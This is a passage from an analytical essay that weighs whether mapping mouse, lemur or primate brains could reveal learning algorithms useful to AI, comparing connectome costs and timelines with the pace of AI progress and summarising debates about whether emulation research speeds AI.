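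Access to human culture isn't enough on its own. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much like a child, and she learned to say about four words. Speech was an unfair test because chimpanzees have poor vocal control, but apes that learned signs or symbols didn't come close to human language either. The brain must differ too, whether in its size, its circuits or an innate interest in what people are saying.

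The cultural explanation makes the chimpanzee claim less important for AI, because language models already get an enormous amount of human culture from text, without a chimpanzee's brain or a child's. If culture accounts for most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, AI developers already have most of what separates the two, and could still learn from a brain only what chimpanzees and people share.

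### What a perfect account would leave out

Suppose researchers knew every synapse, learning rule and drive of a mouse, and had a simulation that behaved like the animal in any situation. The table gives a rough guess at how much of a human brain they could explain without examining one, and how much more they could explain with an equally good account of a chimpanzee.

| Question about people | From a perfect mouse | From a perfect chimpanzee |
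|---|---|---|
| How do synapses in the cortex change? | Probably answered | Very probably answered |
| How do the areas of a large cortex connect? | Mostly unknown | Mostly answered |
| What does the granular prefrontal cortex do? | Disputed | Mostly answered |
| What changes as the brain gets bigger? | Unknown over ten or more doublings | Unknown over about one |
| Why do children pick up language? | Unknown | Mostly unknown |

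An AI developer could start before every question was answered. With a working simulation of a mouse's cortex, the obvious experiment would be to enlarge it, train it on a great deal of data and see what it could do. Whether mice have a prefrontal cortex would matter little if the simulation learned much faster than existing networks. If it didn't, researchers wouldn't know whether the mouse lacked the right circuit or they had enlarged it in the wrong way. A chimpanzee simulation would leave much less doubt of this kind.

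By the test for a minimal model, the chimpanzee brain is the strongest candidate to contain the insight, but nobody can get a perfect account of it. It has about 900 times the volume of a mouse's, and in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees. A small primate might be a better choice.

### Maps of primate brains

The most detailed map of any primate's wiring covers a fragment of human temporal cortex. Surgeons removed the tissue from a woman with epilepsy to reach the source of her seizures, and teams led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard and Viren Jain at Google published the map in 2024. It contains about 57,000 cells, including roughly 16,000 neurons, and about 150 million synapses.

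That is about 9,400 synapses for each neuron, compared with about 4,400 in the mouse cube, although software did most of the counting in both cases. An axon usually makes one synapse with a given partner, but a few pairs of cells share more than 50. Nobody knows whether these strong connections are memories, a normal feature of human cortex or a result of the patient's illness. The fragment is only about 0.17 millimetres thick, so it is missing most of its neurons' branches.

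Maps of whole primate brains are much coarser, showing which areas connect but not which neurons. To make them, researchers inject a dye into one spot in a living animal's cortex, wait for it to travel back along the axons that end there, and see which areas contain dyed cells. The map for the marmoset, a small monkey, covers 117 areas, and the macaque map covers 91. The densities that Magrou and colleagues compare come from these maps.

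Researchers can't inject dyes into living people to trace connections between brain areas. The usual substitute is a brain scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, but Magrou and colleagues explain that these scans can't reveal the direction of a connection and tend to show links between nearly all areas, which is almost certainly wrong.

The grey mouse lemur, a small primate from Madagascar, is probably the best candidate for a complete map. Its brain is about four times the size of a mouse's. Herculano-Houzel's group counted about 255 million neurons in it, including 22 million in the cortex, less than twice as many as in a mouse's cortex. Yet its cortex has primate features. In 2021 Daniel Huber's group in Geneva found that its visual cortex, unlike a mouse's, has columns of cells that respond most to lines at the same angle, and that these columns are nearly as wide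 as a macaque's. The lemur also has some granular prefrontal cortex, though less than monkeys do.

Comparing the mouse with the mouse lemur would therefore separate the size of a cortex from the primate way of building one, which a comparison of mice and people mixes up. Researchers could start with small blocks of cortex from matching areas of the two animals. Any wiring that the lemur shares with the macaque but the mouse lacks would be worth trying in an artificial network. Mouse lemurs breed quickly for primates, but researchers have far fewer genetic tools for them than for mice, and nobody has published a synapse-level map of a whole lemur brain.

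Plans for emulation mostly skip nonhuman primates. The Allen Institute, describing the roadmap by Zanichelli and colleagues in May 2026, lists a worm, a fly, a zebrafish, a mouse and a human. That order makes sense for groups whose final goal is a human emulation, which the institute thinks is likely a few decades away. But the list leaves out the animals that could show what changed between mice and people.

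Marblestone estimates that a human brain is about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and he told Patel that he isn't sure anyone needs to map every neuron in it. He would instead map a whole mouse brain, several other mammals with different social instincts, and only the steering subsystem of a human, the hypothalamus and brainstem. If children learn language partly because of innate drives, this would fill the gap in the bottom row of the table better than a chimpanzee connectome could.

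The human hypothalamus takes up about 4 cubic centimetres and the brainstem about 30. Together they make up less than 3% of the brain, but that is still about 75 times the volume of a mouse brain. The tissue would have to come from someone who had died, and researchers couldn't switch the cells on and off to learn what they do, as they can in mice. Marblestone's plan also takes the cortex from other mammals, so it works only if human cortex learns in much the same way as theirs. Adding a mouse lemur to his list would be a cheap way to check this.

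## The cost and timing of the maps, against the pace of AI

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse or mouse lemur brain. Supporters of a mouse map hope to finish one by about 2030, for roughly a hundredth of the cost experts expected in 2023. But AI is still advancing, and a map can help only if it is finished before AI can do without it.

### What a mouse map would cost

In *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report for the British medical charity Wellcome, experts estimated that proofreading a map of one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years and suggested aiming for a finished map in 10 to 15 years. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites the report's costs of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole job could take 17 years.

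The two proofreading figures are consistent with each other, since they imply a plausible cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. But they also imply only $100 to $300 per neuron, while Schons says that proofreading a mouse neuron now costs about $1,000 and can take 40 hours or more. At that price, 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion. The higher price may reflect more thorough proofreading, because following an axon to every tip takes far longer than correcting the branches near the cell body.

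The cost per neuron of a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map in 1986 to about $100 for recent maps of small animals, halving about every five years. At that rate, the cost per mouse neuron would take about 50 years to fall from $1,000 to $1, so a cheap mouse map needs a new method.

Per-neuron prices also depend on which costs are included. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* puts the cost of the female fly map at more than $40 million, or nearly $300 per neuron. That total probably includes years of tool development that later projects didn't have to pay for.

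Imaging a mouse brain at the speed of the microscopes used for the male fly would take about 42,000 microscope-years. Wellcome's plan allows 100, because it assumes much faster microscopes and because mouse neurons are thicker and don't need such fine images.

### E11 Bio's barcodes

E11 Bio, a non-profit that Andrew Payne founded in 2022, wants to give neurons their own labels. The team injects harmless viruses that carry genes for short protein tags. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the viruses and makes the corresponding tags. The researchers then enlarge the tissue, stain a few tags at a time with glowing antibodies, and photograph the tissue after each round. The pilot used 18 tags, which allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations.

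Suppose software follows an axon into a blurred spot and finds 100 fragments on the other side, only one of which is the continuation. If all tag combinations are equally likely, each wrong fragment has a 1 in 262,144 chance of sharing the axon's barcode, and the chance that any of the 99 does is about 1 in 2,600. In real tissue false matches will be more likely, because some tags will be more common than others and faint ones are easy to misread. About 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode, but this causes errors only where two of them touch.

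Payne predicted in December 2024 that the method could make a mouse map at least 100 times cheaper. Balwit gives the target as one mouse brain in five years for $100 million. Once someone has paid for the microscopes, later maps might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million, though all of these figures are targets.

The $100 million leaves very little for human labour. Payne's breakdown of the older method has $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells. Payne expects light microscopes to make the imaging ten times cheaper and better software to make the tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper:

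imaging: $300 million ÷ 10 = $30 million

tracing: $800 million ÷ 100 to 10 = $8 million to $80 million

At most $62 million would remain for proofreading. Wellcome's lowest estimate for that was $7 billion, so the work has to get at least 110 times cheaper. Storage could also exceed the budget, because keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. The software would have to compress them as they come off the microscope.

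Google's program PATHFINDER, released in 2025, also reduces proofreading. It learned the typical shapes of neurons from thousands that people had already checked, and it rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape. Schons credits it with cutting human work about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to between $90 million and $260 million. E11 Bio could use both methods, since barcodes and shapes give different information.

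So far, E11 Bio has shown a small part of what it needs. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, October 2025) presents the method with a pilot in the mouse hippocampus. According to E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, the pilot covered a sparse set of neurons across 0.01 cubic millimetres. A mouse brain is about 44,000 times larger, and a full map has to include every neuron.

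Payne's plan was to increase the amount of tissue imaged about tenfold each year. Starting from the 2025 pilot, that pace would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030, about six months after the original target. But the newest entries on E11 Bio's blog, from October 2025, describe the pilot, not a larger dataset. One of them announces an Amazon Web Services post that presents the pilot data as "a key first demonstration" of the technology.

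### Other mapping programmes

The largest public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. NINDS, part of the NIH, lists eleven grants, several of them for electron-microscope pipelines that could handle a whole mouse brain. The Allen Institute leads one of the centres. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The map itself would come some years later.

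Other groups have chosen smaller projects. The Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the male fly project plans to map areas beneath the mouse's cortex, according to UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. It also wants to find out how learning changes a fly's brain, which a single map can't show. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map, would rather take on small comparative projects for researchers without access to the equipment than look for another "Mount Everest" to map.

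Boxuan Zhao's group at the University of Illinois maps connections between neurons with RNA barcodes instead of microscopes. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* explains that each neuron gets a barcode, and proteins carry copies of it to the neuron's synapses. The researchers then isolate the synapses and read the two barcodes in each one. They have mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a circuit that joins two regions of the mouse brain, and Zhao hopes to map the whole brain eventually.

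This could become the cheapest method, but it only shows which cells connect. It doesn't measure the size of a synapse or show where on the dendrite it sits, and researchers have used both features to test ideas about how the cortex learns. The cheapest map of a mouse brain might therefore be poorly suited to finding a learning rule.

### One dollar per neuron

A price of $1 per neuron would be a hundredth of today's price for a fly and at most a thousandth of today's price for a mouse. A mouse map would then cost $70 million, close to what E11 Bio is aiming for. The table compares this with a price per unit of volume, set so that a mouse map costs the same either way.

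| Brain | Neurons | Cost at $1 per neuron | Volume (mm³) | Cost at $159,000 per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $140,000 | 0.04 | about $6,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $70 million | 440 | $70 million |
| Zebra finch | 130 million | $130 million | 350 | $56 million |
| Macaque | 6 billion | $6 billion | 85,000 | $14 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | $86 billion | 1.2 million | $190 billion |

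Whether cost is estimated from neuron count or brain volume, the fly is the cheapest to map, followed by the mouse, macaque and human, but the gaps between them change. A fly looks 500 times cheaper than a mouse by neuron count and 11,000 times cheaper by volume. Only the finch changes rank. Its neurons are packed more densely than the mouse's, so it looks cheaper than the mouse by volume but more expensive by neuron count. Volume is the better guide while imaging is the main expense, and neuron count is the better guide while people still have to check each cell.

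A human map would have to cost about one cent per neuron to total $1 billion. Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, even if software does nearly all the proofreading.

Funders could also wait for the price to fall. Marblestone told Patel that the first human genome cost about $3 billion, roughly $1 per letter, and that the price dropped about a million-fold in ten years, after the US government paid companies to compete on cost. Patel asked whether it had been a mistake to buy the first genome instead of investing in the technology. E11 Bio is trying to develop the technology first, which makes sense for anyone who wants to compare many brains but is risky for anyone who needs a single map before a deadline.

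### How the predicted stall has fared

RussellThor wanted a mouse map because he expected current AI to stall before it became transformative. People who expect a stall usually point to things that brains do and language models don't.

The most obvious ability to copy is learning from little data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, about 150,000 times fewer. A language model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Marblestone suspects that any patch of cortex can predict any missing part of its input from any other part, such as a sound from a sight or the reverse, which might explain part of the difference in data. When Patel suggested that developers could train models to fill in every kind of gap, Marblestone agreed that this might work.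 If so, developers wouldn't need a map to copy the ability.

Another argument is that language models don't learn continually. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't get better at a job by doing it for six months, as a new employee does. Patel used this argument in June 2025 to explain why he expected transformative AI later than many in the industry did. Payne lists continual learning among the abilities a mouse map might help AI acquire. Zador's group thought AI would first have to master an animal's physical skills.

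The evidence from 2026 is bad for the idea of a general stall. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported on the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now manage up to 27 hours. METR found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. To reach a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, it would have to double

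log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 times

which would take about 22 months and end in the autumn of 2028. The trend may not last that long, and a model that succeeds half the time on software tasks is not a replacement for an employee. But a stall ought to show up as a slower doubling, and there is no sign of one.

AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. By September 2026 the best score on a revised version was 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). OpenAI models also produced proofs that were not in anyone's training data. In May 2026 one disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In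 December another disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, and a proof-checking program confirmed the main result, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

So the gap in data matters less than it did, though models still train on far more than a child hears. This is probably partly because a computer can check a proof or test a program. Developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that work, which creates data that nobody had to write. The gap should therefore last longest where checking is slow or expensive, such as in running a company or caring for a patient. But METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so checking can't be the whole explanation.

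The gap in continual learning has narrowed less clearly. To finish a 27-hour task, a model has to keep track of what it has tried over the equivalent of three working days, which it can do by writing notes to itself. That doesn't show it would be better at the job after six months, and fixed weights could still hold AI back on work that people take years to learn.

Perception is AI's clearest remaining weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer each question repeatedly, along with close variants, without a mistake. Perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The test uses pictures and requires no movement, so it provides little direct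 evidence about robots. But a robot that misreads a scene will also act wrongly in it, so the results give some support to Zador's view that a mouse can still do things that AI can't.

If AI stalled only in robotics, a connectome would have less to contribute than RussellThor had in mind. The contribution could still be valuable, since much of the economy involves physical work. But if AI can do the research without a body, it might also solve robotics without a brain map.

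### Whether a map could arrive in time

Forecasts of transformative AI still differ by a decade or more. Patel changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of what happened in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation in a debate Patel hosted the same month. Marblestone guessed about ten years, or about 2035, when Patel interviewed him around the end of 2025.

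The table compares these dates with those for a mouse map, using RussellThor's figure of two years to get from the map to a working algorithm.

| Mouse map finished | Algorithm ready | In time for 2030? | In time for 2035? | In time for 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 (E11 Bio's target) | End of 2031 | No | Yes, by about three years | Yes |
| 2033 (early end of Wellcome's range) | 2035 | No | Barely | Yes |
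| 2038 (late end of Wellcome's range) | 2040 | No | No | Barely |

Two years is optimistic, given that convolutional networks took decades. If it takes ten years, even E11 Bio's target would help only if Erdil is right, and then by a matter of months.

The maps could come sooner. Money can easily speed up imaging, because 100 microscopes could do in one year what 20 do in five. Balwit says each costs several million dollars, so 100 would cost several hundred million. Proofreading is mostly looking at images, which AI may soon do as well as people. With more microscopes and AI proofreading, someone could finish a mouse map within about two or three years of deciding to pay for it. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process that much, because chemistry sets the pace of many steps and they have to happen one after another. AI good enough to make the map cheap might also not need it.

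Marblestone concedes much of this. When Patel asked him what AI timelines would make the research relevant, he said it isn't very relevant in an "AI 2027" scenario, named after a widely read forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. A connectome might then "slightly" change some things, he said. He thinks it would matter if transformative AI were about ten years away and funders made a concerted effort costing up to a few billion dollars.

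He also doesn't claim that language models can't get there, but he has doubts because they resemble brains so little. He would have been much more confident that AI was on the right path if the more brain-like methods that researchers favoured ten years ago had produced a system as capable as GPT-5.

A map of reward circuits could help make AI safer if developers eventually switch to a brain-like design, even after language models have transformed the economy. People would still need to be making the important design decisions by then. Patel pointed out that researchers can already look inside language models to see how they represent goals. Marblestone replied that nobody can do this with a brain-like AI yet, because none exists.

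### The estimate that $100 million buys one day

A memo posted on LessWrong in 2026 estimates that spending $100 million on brain emulation research before general AI arrives would make general AI arrive about a day sooner. Anthropic's Claude helped the author write the main text and produced most of the appendix that contains this estimate.

The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, which the memo puts at 3%, by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would pay for. The second share is about 7%, based on spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

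3% × 7% = 0.21% of a year ≈ 0.8 days

The low estimates, 1% and 5%, give 0.2 days, and the high ones, 10% and 10%, give about four.

To get the 3%, the memo lists 20 important ideas in deep learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the artificial neural network and the convolutional network, both more than 35 years old. It weakly influenced five others and had no influence on the remaining 13, which include backpropagation and the transformer. The memo also compares the $100 billion to $200 billion a year that companies and governments spend on AI research with the few billion they spend on the kind of neuroscience that could help it. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the money, AI companies would be foolish not to fund it heavily.

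Counting ideas equally is a rough method. Without the neural network there would be no deep learning, yet it counts the same as dropout, a training trick from 2012. The budget argument also depends on companies recognising good long-term bets, which they often don't. Correcting for both might raise the 3% to 10%, but that still gives less than three days.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats the $100 million as average neuroscience spending. RussellThor claims that one particular project could reveal the missing idea, and an average can't test that. The memo does allow for a sudden breakthrough, assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience speeds AI up by five years, for an expected gain of one year per decade, or 10%. But it then gives the $100 million only its usual 7% share of the credit.

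It is easier to judge the result by asking what it implies about a single bet. Five years is about 1,800 days. An expected gain of 0.8 days is therefore the same as a 1 in 2,400 chance of gaining five years. That seems too low for a complete mouse connectome, if $100 million really could pay for one. The earlier calculation that counted AI's progress as evidence gave a 33% chance that a mouse map would show the missing insight. Suppose there is also a one in four chance that the map comes in time, and a one in ten chance that researchers spot the idea and make it work at scale before AI gets there by another route:

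0.33 × 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.8%

0.8% × 5 years ≈ 15 days

These numbers are guesses, but they raise the expected gain to about 20 times the memo's, which is still only two weeks. Two weeks is an average, and more than 99 times out of 100 the map would not change the arrival date at all. The five years may also be too high, because no map can bring transformative AI forward by five years if it is only four years away.

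### The fear that partial emulations would help AI

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum treats the rare case as a danger. Its author thinks a complete emulation of a person would be good for humanity, because it would have human values and could help people get through the arrival of AI. But research would produce partial emulations on the way, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over hours, and AI companies are better than anyone at turning such models into more capable systems. The author concludes that research towards emulation does harm until it fully succeeds, and that by far the most likely outcome is stopping after solving somewhere from 5% to 95% of the problem.

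The essay also considers ways around this and rejects them. A secret project would need to be large and last for years, so it would probably leak. A project could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex, which an AI company could train. Researchers could leave out learning and copy only the fast electrical signals. Such a copy might behave like a person for half a minute but couldn't form lasting memories, and according to the essay it would be about as useful as the language models people already have. Filling gaps in the data with machine learning is worse still, because it adds ability without adding anything human.

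The first step of the argument, that partial emulations come first, holds up well, and the model of the fly's feeding circuit is arguably one already. The evidence for the next step, that AI companies would make good use of them, is much weaker. The fly model has been public since 2024 and the two learning rules in single mouse neurons since 2025, with no visible effect on AI. The author's answer is that neuroscience hasn't got far enough to produce anything worth using, and that the $500 million behind Flourish is a sign that others would use it. This may be right, but if so, the record so far is not evidence for or against the argument.

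The argument also depends on AI companies being short of good algorithms. If they reach transformative AI by about 2030 with current methods, partial emulations arriving in the 2030s will add little to the danger. The essay's warning and the memo's estimate of one day conflict less than they seem to, because the memo averages over every outcome and the essay is about the outcome in which the research works.

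According to the memo, brain emulation is worth funding mainly if governments halt the development of more powerful AI, because a pause would give researchers time to finish an emulation before AI overtakes it. Even then, $100 million spent now would bring the first human emulation forward by only about nine days. But a pause would also make partial emulations more dangerous. If the brain's learning algorithm needs far less data and computing power than today's methods, a small group could use it in secret, and a ban enforced by monitoring large data centres might miss it.

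The essay's author is least sure about projects like E11 Bio's, which map a brain without trying to work out how it learns, and concedes that they may do more good than harm. Byrnes also separated mapping a brain from working out how it learns when he argued for mapping. That distinction depends on a map revealing little about the learning rule. If Marblestone is right that a map would help theorists pick the correct rule from a short list, a published mouse connectome would help AI companies find the rule, which the essay's author wants to keep from them.
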